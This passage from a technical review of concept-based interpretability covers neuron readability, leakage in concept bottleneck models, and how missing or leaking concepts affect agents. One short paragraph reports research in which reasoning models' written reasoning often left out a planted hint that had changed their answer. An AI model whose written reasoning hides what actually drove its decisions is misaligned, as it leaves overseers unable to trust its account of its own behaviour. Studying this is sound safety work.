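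In image networks, the trend with depth is reversed. Rocchi–Henry and colleagues found that the later stages of ResNet-50 predicted named concepts best. The input may explain the difference, because an image network starts from pixels and has to build up a concept such as a wing, whereas a chess network starts from pieces that people have already named. Deeper layers are therefore not consistently closer to human concepts or further from them. An agent that plays from a screen starts from pixels, as an image network does, but its last layers also have to choose an action, as a chess network's do.

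Lomasov and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 240 positions, labelled by strong players, from Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Classifiers trained on ordinary chess became less accurate. On knight outposts, the accuracy of the best kind fell from 84% to 72%. The paper's summary gives the typical drop as 10–20%, but its detailed results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the classifier. The classifiers' accuracy therefore depended partly on familiar positions, though most still did better than chance on unfamiliar ones.

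The classifiers also learned from human labels, so even a high score doesn't show that a search without labels would find the same concepts.

### Reading single neurons

Some researchers now skip the autoencoder and read the network's own neurons. This avoids one source of the seed problem because a trained network's neurons stay the same in every analysis, although retraining the network could still produce different ones. Arora and colleagues showed that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

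The boldest claim is in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, a difference Cammarata attributes to better tools and newer models.

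In Cammarata's view, many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things had started by responding to one thing and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job, and the essay is explicitly a working hypothesis.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from a related model. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate when the alternatives were random passages. This test is fairly easy, because a description can be much too broad and still exclude most random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activity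 with a simulation based only on the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair. The tests apply mainly to strong activations, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

A neuron can also be easy to describe without corresponding to a human concept. In work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) studied both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the John credited with the fourth Gospel. "Adds the word John" is a clear and apparently accurate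 description, but people don't otherwise group a hacking tool with an apostle. An existing automatic description, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention John.

People care about identifying harmful text, so it makes a better test of human alignment. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons that seemed to respond to such text, without training on labelled examples. They found that the model's training had produced something close to the human category. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on human labels.

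Even if every neuron were readable, a decision might involve too many of them to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold, and someone following a decision step by step would have to read all of them.

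### An experiment that would settle the matter for agents

The studies above test one or two of the three properties at a time, and mostly in models that don't act. Atari games would allow a much more direct test for agents, because the game's memory contains the true positions of the objects. An experiment could go as follows:

1. Researchers train several ordinary deep agents on each game without concept labels. They search each agent for concepts several times, using both autoencoders and neurons, and keep the concepts that reappear.
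2. People look at frames where a concept is active and name it in a form that a program can calculate, such as "vertical distance from paddle to ball". They do this before seeing any data from the game's memory.
3. The researchers compare the concept's value with the named quantity in modified games that separate it from its usual companions, such as the version of Pong with a motionless opponent.
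4. They change the concept's value inside the agent and check whether the action changes as the name implies.
5. They repeat the procedure on untrained agents and on soft-frozen autoencoders, to see how many concepts pass by chance. Agents with a named bottleneck would show what a good score looks like.

The measure of success should be how much of the agent's behaviour depends on concepts that pass the tests in steps 3 and 4. Counting the concepts that pass would be misleading, because if 90% passed but the other 10% accounted for half of the concepts' effect on the agent's actions, a reader who trusted the names would misunderstand much of what the agent does.

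If most of the effect passed through correctly named concepts in many games, the missing guarantee that Delfosse and colleagues warn about would matter little for agents like these. The names people give to discovered concepts would be unreliable if trained agents did no better than the controls. Existing evidence suggests a result in between, with common concepts matching fairly well and rare ones often missing or misnamed. The experiment would be less useful for a game like chess, because a program can read the positions of the pieces from the board but can't calculate everything that players mean by an attack.

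## Whether named concepts keep their meaning inside the network

People who name concepts in advance also rely on the names being accurate. Training with labels makes a concept's value agree with its name, but it doesn't stop the value from carrying other information. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bird model may have gained some of its accuracy from such leakage.

### Two photographs of young people

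*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates leakage with a model that classifies celebrity photographs as male or female using concepts such as "young". The name of a basketball team in the picture makes "male" more likely. Team names aren't on the list of concepts, so the model can improve its accuracy by storing this clue in the value for "young".

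In an invented example, one photograph shows a young woman and another shows an equally young man in a team shirt. The encoder scores "young" at 0.91 for the woman and 0.99 for the man, and anyone checking the concept would mark both values as correct. The predictor computes 100 × (young) − 95 and answers "male" if the result is above zero. It gets −4 for the woman and +4 for the man, so it answers correctly for both using only the "young" score.

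An explanation of the second decision would attribute the answer "male" to the person's youth, which is misleading. Correcting a concept's value can also introduce an error. If a user sets "young" to 1 in the first photograph because the woman is clearly young, the result rises to +5 and the answer changes from "female", which was right, to "male".

The formal definition uses mutual information. I(A;B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If C is a concept's true value, Ĉ the model's value for it and Y the correct answer, the concept leaks when

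I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y).

The model's value for the concept (Ĉ) gives more information about the answer (Y) than the true value (C) does. Suppose the photographs show equal numbers of men and women, and half of each group is young. Knowing whether someone is young then gives no information about their sex, so I(C;Y) = 0. If the model scores every young man 0.99, every young woman 0.91 and everyone else 0.05, its score identifies the person's sex in half of the photographs, so I(Ĉ;Y) = 0.5 bits.

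Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls this task leakage and distinguishes it from leakage between concepts, where the model's value for concept i says more about concept j than the true value of i does:

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

For example, the value for "black wings" might be slightly higher when the bird's tail is also black. Someone who corrects that value would then also change the information the predictor gets about the tail.

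*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of why it could be dangerous for a named concept to carry other information. A model recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. If the model stores signs of spreading in the value for "grade", a doctor who corrects the grade also erases those signs without knowing they were there.

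### The discoveries of 2021

Mahinpei and colleagues documented the problem a year after Koh and colleagues' paper, showing that a predictor can exploit the extra information in continuous concept values. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei's group found that yes-or-no values leak as well, though less.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. If such a model relies on its concept, it should do about as well as a predictor given the concept's true value. With the true values, the average error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. With joint training, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 for joint training with all ten concepts.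 The neuron meant to represent the concept was apparently passing on an estimate of the grade.

When the encoder learned from the concept labels alone, the errors were 0.56 to 0.79, close to those with the true values. The main cause therefore seems to be joint training, which adjusts the concept values to reduce the error on the answer. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that training the two parts independently may be the only way to get all the intended benefits of concept bottlenecks.

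They also made importance maps for the bird model's concepts. The map for "leg color" did not highlight the legs, and the map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, even with independent training. Importance maps are weak evidence, but this result is plausible because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so an encoder could recognise the species and infer the colour of the legs without using that part of the image.

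### Why the layer was never a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training goal. The concept penalty requires each neuron's value to contain all the information about its concept, but allows it to contain other information too. In the extreme case, a neuron could encode the entire photograph in the later decimal places of its value and still predict its concept perfectly.

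Their remedy is to add a term to the training goal that penalises everything in the value that the label can't predict. For yes-or-no concepts, and apart from constant factors, training minimises

L = L_answer + β L_concepts + γ Σ (zⱼ − mⱼ)².

Here, zⱼ is a neuron's raw value before conversion to a probability, and mⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Under the usual conversion, the two scores for "young" in the earlier example have raw values of 2.3 and 4.6. The new term pulls both towards 3. Training also adds random noise to the values, which obscures any remaining difference.

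To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant factors off the list of concepts. They estimated how much of the uncertainty about those factors the concept layer removes, beyond what the true concept labels already reveal. The table compares ordinary bottlenecks with ones trained using the largest γ. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, with remedy | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with remedy |
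|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (MPI3D) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Rendered shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

In the top two rows, the ordinary bottlenecks scored almost perfectly, but very little of that performance came from the listed concepts. This could not be detected from concept accuracy, which was 100% with and without the remedy. The ordinary bottleneck for rendered shapes even kept information about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the answer.

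Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against their method, because it came from information that the concepts don't name. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well the named concepts work by themselves, but it won't persuade someone who needs the right answer. The remedy also worked much better on the first two data sets, where a few known factors determine each image, than on ordinary photographs. On photographs of everyday objects, it lowered accuracy by three percentage points and removed hardly any leakage.

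### Measuring leakage in models that look equally good

Since accurate concepts can still leak, researchers need a separate measure. Parisini and colleagues define a concepts-task leakage score for each concept,

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)),

where H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the "young" example, H(Y) is 1 bit if there are as many men as women, so the score is 0.5. A second score, ICL, makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts.

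They show why such scores are needed with two models of rendered shapes that both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the answers. The models differed only in λ, the weight of the concept labels in training, which was 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. When the researchers replaced every concept with its true value, the model with the larger λ did as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts. The other model's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. Increasing λ generally reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

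In eight tests, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older score. CTL is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't replace correcting the concepts and checking the answers. Passing that check doesn't prove that a model is free of leakage either, because Parisini and colleagues point out that a model can leak and still respond well to corrections.

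Makonnen and colleagues instead measure I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information about the answer that all the model's concept values provide beyond all the true labels. If the value for "black wings" also carries information about a black tail, CTL may count that as leakage, but I(Y;Ĉ|C) doesn't if "black tail" is on the list, because the true labels already include it. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly fell as the leakage decreased. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information, so small differences between models aren't reliable.

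Labelling errors can also distort leakage scores. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020 used the same collection of bird photographs, in which some labels are wrong or missing. If an encoder recognises black wings more reliably than the annotators did, its value will carry more information about the species than the label does, and a leakage score will include that extra information. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid the problem by generating artificial data, such as pictures of fictional robots, for which the true concepts and the rule for the answer are known exactly.

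### Labels from foundation models

Human labels are expensive, so many developers now get labels from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for general use. Debole and colleagues tested three foundation models that process both images and text, using pictures that already had reference labels. They measured precision, the share of concepts a model marked as present that were actually present, and recall, the share of present concepts that the model found.

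On bird photographs, the best annotator had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On faces, the best annotator scored a little under 0.7 on both. On rendered shapes, the best scored only about 0.3, even though the concepts were simple shapes and colours. Debole and colleagues suspect that these artificial images were too unlike the ones the annotators had learned from.

Bottlenecks trained on poor labels could still give good answers. On the face data set, those trained on machine-made labels scored 0.95 to 0.99 out of 1 on the answer, compared with 0.95 for one trained on human labels. Their concepts scored only 0.32 to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the one trained on human labels. The concept score is an AUC, for which 0.5 normally corresponds to guessing, so values this low are odd and the exact figures may be unreliable. But on all three data sets, concepts learned from machine-made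 labels were less accurate than those learned from human labels.

Machine-made labels had a mixed effect on leakage. To measure it, the researchers gave a simple classifier only the concepts that should be least useful for the answer and checked whether it did better with the model's values than with the true ones. On the faces, three of the four bottlenecks with machine-made labels leaked clearly more than the one with human labels, and the fourth leaked about as much. On the birds, all four leaked less. The annotators were small by current standards, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Better labels would still not remove leakage, because it also occurs with human labels.

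In one popular design, the concepts hardly matter at all. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe models that take the output f(x) of a pretrained image network, multiply it by a table of weights W_c to get the concept values, and multiply those by another table W_f to get the answer. But

W_f (W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c) f(x) = W f(x),

so the two steps are equivalent to a single one that skips the concepts. With enough concepts, the final step can undo whatever the middle one did. Models of this kind identified over 85% of images from 100 categories when their "concepts" were random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and again when they were terms from Roman law.

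Tapli and colleagues propose making the encoder nonlinear so that the two tables no longer combine into one. Nonlinear encoders can still leak, however, as Koh and colleagues' did.

In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a train might get the labels of an apple, and retrained the models. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 1% accuracy on a task with 100 categories. The label-free concept bottleneck, a widely used model with machine-made labels, still scored 65%, about as well as with the right labels.

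### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, so the missing information has to pass through the network some other way, and designers should control where it goes.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency. If R is the part of the concept layer that doesn't stand for any named concept, then

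I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C),

meaning that R contains nearly everything in the input X that is relevant to the answer and missing from the named concepts. The other condition, localisation, requires the information about each named concept to be in the part of the layer that changes when someone corrects that concept. To encourage both, training includes an extra penalty for wrong answers after every named concept has received its true value.

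In the main experiment, the models were given only 22 of the usual 112 attributes for identifying birds. An independently trained bottleneck, which should leak very little, got 47.6% right. A model with the same 22 concepts, 500 unlabelled neurons and the extra penalty got 73.3% right. It predicted the concepts about as accurately as the bottleneck did and responded better to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the two models' five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two bottlenecks trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the extra penalty, the average fell to 2.0. He concludes that critics who call such a model less interpretable need to say by what measure.

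One possible measure is the share of decisions a reader can explain. The model with unlabelled neurons was right about 26 percentage points more often, so for at least a quarter of the photographs, a correct answer probably depended on something not on the list. Five large weights on named concepts don't rule this out, because 500 small ones can outweigh them. The defence is most convincing when the extra information has its own channel and the model outputs how much passes through it, as Steerling-8B does for its residual. It is much weaker for the value of "young" in the earlier example, where the extra information was hidden under a name that didn't describe it.

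*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. Correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding exactly.

Suppose an encoder overestimates bone spurs in x-rays from one machine, and the unlabelled neurons have learned to subtract the excess. If a radiologist corrects the value for "bone spurs", those neurons still subtract the excess, so the grade is too low.

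The extra penalty doesn't reliably prevent this when someone corrects only a few concepts, because it applies to the case where all of them are correct. Few users will check hundreds of concepts, so most corrections will be partial. Verghese and colleagues add a second penalty, which applies whenever error increases as concepts are corrected one after another. Together, the two penalties made harmful corrections much rarer and their harm much smaller, without reducing accuracy.

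### Yes-or-no concepts and latent classes

A simpler remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before it reaches the predictor. The scores of 0.91 and 0.99 both become 1, and the difference between them disappears. Parisini and colleagues say that such "hard" bottlenecks can't leak by construction, which seems to contradict Mahinpei and colleagues' finding. This is probably because Parisini and colleagues use "hard" only for models whose encoder and predictor are trained independently. If they are trained together, the encoder can still output 1 in borderline cases when that improves the final prediction, and the predictor can learn to exploit the pattern.

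Rounding also discards legitimate information about how certain the encoder is. In Park's comparison, accuracy fell only slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds and from 39.3% to 38.0% on images from 100 categories.

Park's latent-class model, published in November 2026, also gives the predictor only yes-or-no concepts but takes account of which ones occur together. It learns a set of profiles, such as "uniformly black bird", without labels for them. Each profile k has a weight πₖ for the image x and a probability pₖⱼ for each concept j, and the probability of a combination of concepts c is

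p(c|x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) Πⱼ pₖⱼ^cⱼ (1 − pₖⱼ)^(1−cⱼ).

Suppose two profiles are equally likely, and black wings and a black tail each have a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. At first, the probability of a black tail is 0.5. If a user confirms that the wings are black, the probability of the first profile rises to 0.9 by Bayes' rule, and the probability of a black tail becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

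One correction can therefore improve many concepts. On the birds, five corrections raised accuracy from 72% to 97%, while an ordinary hard bottleneck improved from 67% to 77%. The advantage is probably smaller in most applications, because all birds of a species have the same labels in this dataset, so a few true values almost identify the species. On a task with ten kinds of object, accuracy averaged 84.5% over the full series of corrections, compared with 81.9% for the hard bottleneck. With shuffled labels, both models did no better than guessing among 100 categories, so Park found no sign of leakage.

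However, a reader who sees "black tail: 0.82" in a profile can't tell whether the model detected a black tail in the photograph or inferred it from the wings.

No remedy for leakage makes up for an incomplete list of concepts. A model without leakage loses any information the input contains about the answer beyond the named concepts, I(Y;X|C). Almudévar and colleagues found the same loss in models that pass on yes-or-no concepts. Those models reached 24% accuracy on the robot-arm images, about the same as with Almudévar and colleagues' own remedy.

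### Why a fixed formula cannot leak

These measurements all come from classifiers, but training can create the same incentive in agents. Grupen and colleagues' agents, for instance, learn concepts and how to play at the same time, so the value for "distance to the nearest opponent" could come to encode information about the best move as well as the distance.

SCoBots avoid this because their relation functions are fixed formulas. The subtraction in the earlier Skiing example has no weights to train, so training can't turn a distance of 22 into 22.08 when the agent should steer right. If the positions are correct, the computed distance equals the true distance, so I(Ĉ;Y) = I(C;Y) and there is no leakage.

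The formula's inputs can still be wrong if the object extractor makes a mistake. If designers train the extractor together with the policy, leakage can also return, because the extractor can encode a move by shifting a flag's reported position by a fraction of a pixel. Protection against leakage therefore depends on training the extractor separately or reading positions from the game's memory, as SCoBots do.

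A fixed formula doesn't prevent shortcuts either. In Pong, the shortcut was a distance that meant exactly what its name said.

### Reasoning written in words

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can be easy to read and still omit something that changed the answer. The answer also depends directly on the prompt, so information can bypass the written reasoning just as it can bypass an incomplete list of concepts. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.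 Newer models may differ, and the test covers only influences that the researchers planted.

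## What an agent loses when its concepts are fixed in advance

If an agent's named concepts don't leak other information, the agent can base its actions only on those concepts. It must then act the same way in any two situations with the same concept values, even if they call for opposite actions. Researchers call this grouping of situations a state abstraction, and the theory of state abstraction offers a way to work out how much worse an agent performs when a concept is missing.

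### Two kinds of ghost

Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man are usually deadly, but they sometimes turn blue briefly, and the player can then eat them for points. Suppose blue and deadly ghosts are equally common, and that approaching a blue ghost is worth +10, approaching a deadly one is worth −50, and fleeing is worth 0.

An agent with a concept for colour approaches the harmless ghosts and flees the deadly ones, so it averages (10 + 0)/2 = 5 points per encounter. For an agent without that concept, approaching averages (10 − 50)/2 = −20 points, so its best option is to flee every time and score 0. More training can't recover the 5 points. Experts removed colour from the SCoBots' concepts in Pong, where it makes no difference, but the same decision would lower the agent's score here.

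The loss depends on how often the agent meets each kind of ghost. If a share p of ghosts is harmless, the agent with the colour concept averages 10p points per encounter, and the agent without it averages 60p − 50 or 0, whichever is higher. The gap is largest, at about 8.3 points, when five ghosts in six are harmless. When 99 in 100 are harmless, the gap is only 0.5 points, even though the agent without the concept approaches every ghost and dies in one encounter out of a hundred.

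A missing concept may also do little harm if other concepts make up for it. Ghosts turn blue when the player eats a power pellet, so an agent that knew the time since the last pellet could mostly do without knowing their colour.

### A limit on the loss

The loss is harder to calculate when each action affects later ones. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly afterwards, where a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its value for some γ below 1. The abstraction error ε of a list of concepts is the largest difference between Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a) for any action and any two situations with the same concept values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved that in every situation

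(reward of a perfect agent) − (reward of the best agent for the grouped situations) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

If ε is zero, the agent loses nothing, so a list can safely omit anything that never changes the value of an action, such as the colour of the walls.

For larger values of ε, the limit is usually too loose to be useful. The ghost example has a single decision, so γ = 0. The error ε is 60, the difference between +10 and −50, so the limit is 120, but the agent loses at most 10 points, by fleeing a harmless ghost. Abel and colleagues note that the limit becomes meaningless once it exceeds the highest possible total reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that total is 100, and the limit is below it only if ε is below 0.005.

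The error also counts differences that don't affect the agent's choice. If a second kind of deadly ghost took away 500 points instead of 50, giving both kinds the same concept values would make ε 450. The agent would choose just as well, because it should flee from both.

### Choosing concepts by their effect on decisions

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, used this theory to pick a short list of concepts from a long one. Their candidates are yes-or-no statements, such as whether the paddle is above the middle of the screen. Testing every possible list would mean training a policy for each, and they prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), works as follows:

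1. An ordinary agent learns the task, and a second network estimates Q.
2. The agent plays for 200,000 steps while the program records which combinations of candidate concepts occur. In Pong, 228 candidates produced only 1,951 combinations.
3. For each pair of combinations, the program calculates D, the largest difference in Q for any action.
4. An optimisation program chooses at most k concepts so that the sum of D over the pairs they fail to separate is as small as possible. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs that call for different actions.
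5. A new agent learns to play using only the chosen concepts.

Suppose a ghost can be harmless or deadly and on the left or the right, which gives four situations. D is 60 between a harmless and a deadly ghost and 0 between two ghosts of the same kind. If k is 1, choosing "left or right" groups each harmless ghost with the deadly ghost on the same side, so D over the two pairs sums to 120. Choosing colour, which separates harmless ghosts from deadly ones, gives a sum of 0, so DRS picks colour.

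Raman and colleagues compared DRS with three simpler methods: choosing at random, choosing the concepts that vary most, and ranking each concept separately by how well it explains Q. Each method could keep a quarter of the candidate concepts. With perfectly accurate concept values, DRS beat the best of the others by 159% at balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), 44% at dosing insulin for simulated diabetes patients, 28% at finding a way through a locked door (MiniGrid) and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. When networks had to estimate the concepts from images, either DRS or a variant that allows for errors outscored the other methods or came close to the best possible score in all four tasks tested.

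In MiniGrid, DRS consistently chose concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which two of the simpler methods left out. But the large percentages are partly due to how badly those methods did. Even a well-chosen list of concepts can be too short. On a scale from 0 to 100, the CartPole agent reached only 38 with two concepts, and 77 with three concepts whose values were 95% accurate.

Raman and colleagues' proof also does not cover the version of DRS they tested, so the evidence for that version comes from their experiments. They prove that DRS finds the list with the smallest ε if it separates pairs strictly in order of D and drops the 75% rule. In the experiments, they kept the 75% rule and dropped the strict order, after the strict order had made the CartPole agent worse.

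In a test on bird photographs, when set to select 112 of the data set's 312 attributes, DRS chose the same ones that researchers usually select by hand. With only 80 attributes, it came within 0.6% of the accuracy achieved with the usual list. Choosing the attributes that vary most also reproduced the usual list, so the test shows that a program can replace manual selection but gives no reason to prefer DRS over this simpler method.

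DRS can't add a concept that nobody proposed. If two situations match on every candidate concept, it treats them as the same from the start. The same calculation could also be used to look for gaps, because a large difference in Q between two such situations would mean that the candidates omit something important. In Ms. Pac-Man, this might show that a concept for a route through the maze is missing. A person would still have to work out how the two situations differ.

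### The price of labels

Adding a concept to the list usually means labelling observations with its value. When an agent learns its concepts while it learns to play, the standard method uses the correct concept values for every training observation. In the five tasks studied in *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024), that came to between 1 and 15 million observations. The paper's own method uses labels for a few thousand at most.

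LICORICE saves labels in three ways. It spreads them over several rounds, because a beginner and an expert see different parts of a game. In each round, the current agent plays, annotators label some of what it saw, the concept network learns from the labels, and then the rest of the policy learns with the concept network frozen. LICORICE also skips most frames at random, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Finally, it trains five concept networks and requests labels where they disagree most. For concepts with separate categories, the disagreement is

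1 − (share of networks that give the most common answer).

If three networks classify a door as open and two as closed, the disagreement is 0.4.

The table gives the reward as a share of what an agent earned when it learned from the true concept values.

| Task | Concepts | Observations labelled, standard method | Observations labelled, LICORICE | Reward, correct labels | Reward, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
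| CartPole | 4 | 4 million | 500 | 100% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 12 | 4 million | 300 | 99% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 1 million | 300 | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 8 | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | 22% |
| Pong | 7 | 10 million | 5,000 | 100% | 13% |

Each labelled observation needs a value for every concept, so Pong required 35,000 values, which a small team could provide. In these experiments, all the labels came from the games' code or memory and were correct, whereas human annotators would make some mistakes.

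The results with GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, show how much mistakes can matter. In DoorKey, it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open. In CartPole, it estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well but their speeds badly. In Boxing, it placed the fighters more than five pixels off in 82% of cases. Current models would probably do much better, but developers would still need to check the models' labels against some correct ones.

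An agent can earn a high reward with inaccurate concept values, so their accuracy has to be checked separately. In Pong, an agent that used all its labels on the first 5,000 observations earned 98% of the reference reward, although 54% of its concept values were wrong. Many of those errors may be small, since a value counts as wrong if it is off by a single step. Even so, someone who relied on the reward would not have known that the displayed values were unreliable.

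In CartPole and Pong, the reference reward is also the highest the game allows, so the agent lost no reward by using named concepts, even though the Pong list left out the opponent. The four CartPole concepts are the same quantities that Raman and colleagues split into yes-or-no statements, which suggests that much of their agent's loss came from replacing numbers with a few coarse thresholds.

### What a missing concept does to the named ones

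Correcting an agent's named concepts can't make up for a missing one. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on their pictures of fictional robots, where the shape of the feet helps determine a robot's type. One bottleneck model had a general concept for pointed feet. Another had a separate concept for each of the six kinds of foot in the training pictures, but the test pictures contained ten kinds. With every listed concept corrected, the second model identified 92% of the robots with familiar feet but 77% of those with unfamiliar feet, because its concepts were too specific. The model with the general concept identified 93% and 91%.

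Three other designs could pass extra information outside the named concepts, but with the incomplete list none of them did better than an ordinary network. One of them encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet, since a probe trained on robots with those feet recovered it with 99% accuracy. But the part of the model that chose the answer had been trained only on familiar feet and couldn't use this information. An unlabelled channel therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can make up for a missing concept.

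A missing concept can also make the named ones seem to contradict each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But digging down brings the traveller closer to both poles, which the traveller can't explain without a concept of depth.

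To detect such cases, they train a concept bottleneck and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations. Let q₁ and q₂ be the directions of two named concepts and d a discovered direction. With similarities that run from −1 to 1, the three are frustrated if

sign of sim(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign of sim(q₁, d) × sim(q₂, d).

Suppose two named concepts oppose each other, with a similarity of −0.3, while a discovered direction d has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 with them. The product of d's two similarities is +0.30, so its sign conflicts with that of the similarity between the concepts. The frustration of the pair is the largest absolute value of this product over all discovered directions that conflict.

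Ordinary cosine similarity treats every direction in the activations as equally important. Parisini and colleagues instead weight directions by their effect on the answer. They train an unrestricted network on the task and look at inputs where its probability p for the answer is neither very high nor very low. If g is the gradient of its score, the list of how strongly each activation affects it, they use

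F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ, and sim(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu × vᵀFv).

They also derive a formula for the best accuracy possible with the named concepts alone. In a simple case with one named concept n and one missing concept m, the answer is "yes" when n + m is above zero. Both follow bell curves, and m equals r × n plus an independent part that varies as much as n. The formula then reduces to

best accuracy = ½ + arctan(1 + r)/π for r above −1.

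The best accuracy is 75% when m and n are unrelated (r = 0), 81% when m tends to reinforce n (r = 0.5), and 65% when m tends to cancel n (r = −0.5). The accuracy lost by leaving out a concept therefore depends on both its importance and how it relates to the named concepts.

In 600 artificial data sets, frustration lowered the accuracy of both the bottleneck and its named concepts. The unrestricted network did about equally well whether the missing concept conflicted with the named ones or reinforced them. The weighted measure detected the conflict, but ordinary similarity did not.

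The evidence from real data is weaker. One task was to recognise sarcastic headlines using positive sentiment, negative sentiment and intensity of language. The two sentiments oppose each other, but both increase with intensity. The other task was to tell gulls from terns by their white upperparts, gull-like shape and solid wing pattern. In both tasks, the frustration between the first two concepts was higher when the model lacked the third (p = 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). The researchers had also picked concepts they knew would conflict. The measure seems to respond to a known gap, but nobody has shown that it can find an unknown one, or tested it on an agent.

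If it works for agents, the most frustrating discovered direction would be a natural place to look for the missing concept. Someone would then have to interpret that direction and add the concept to the list.

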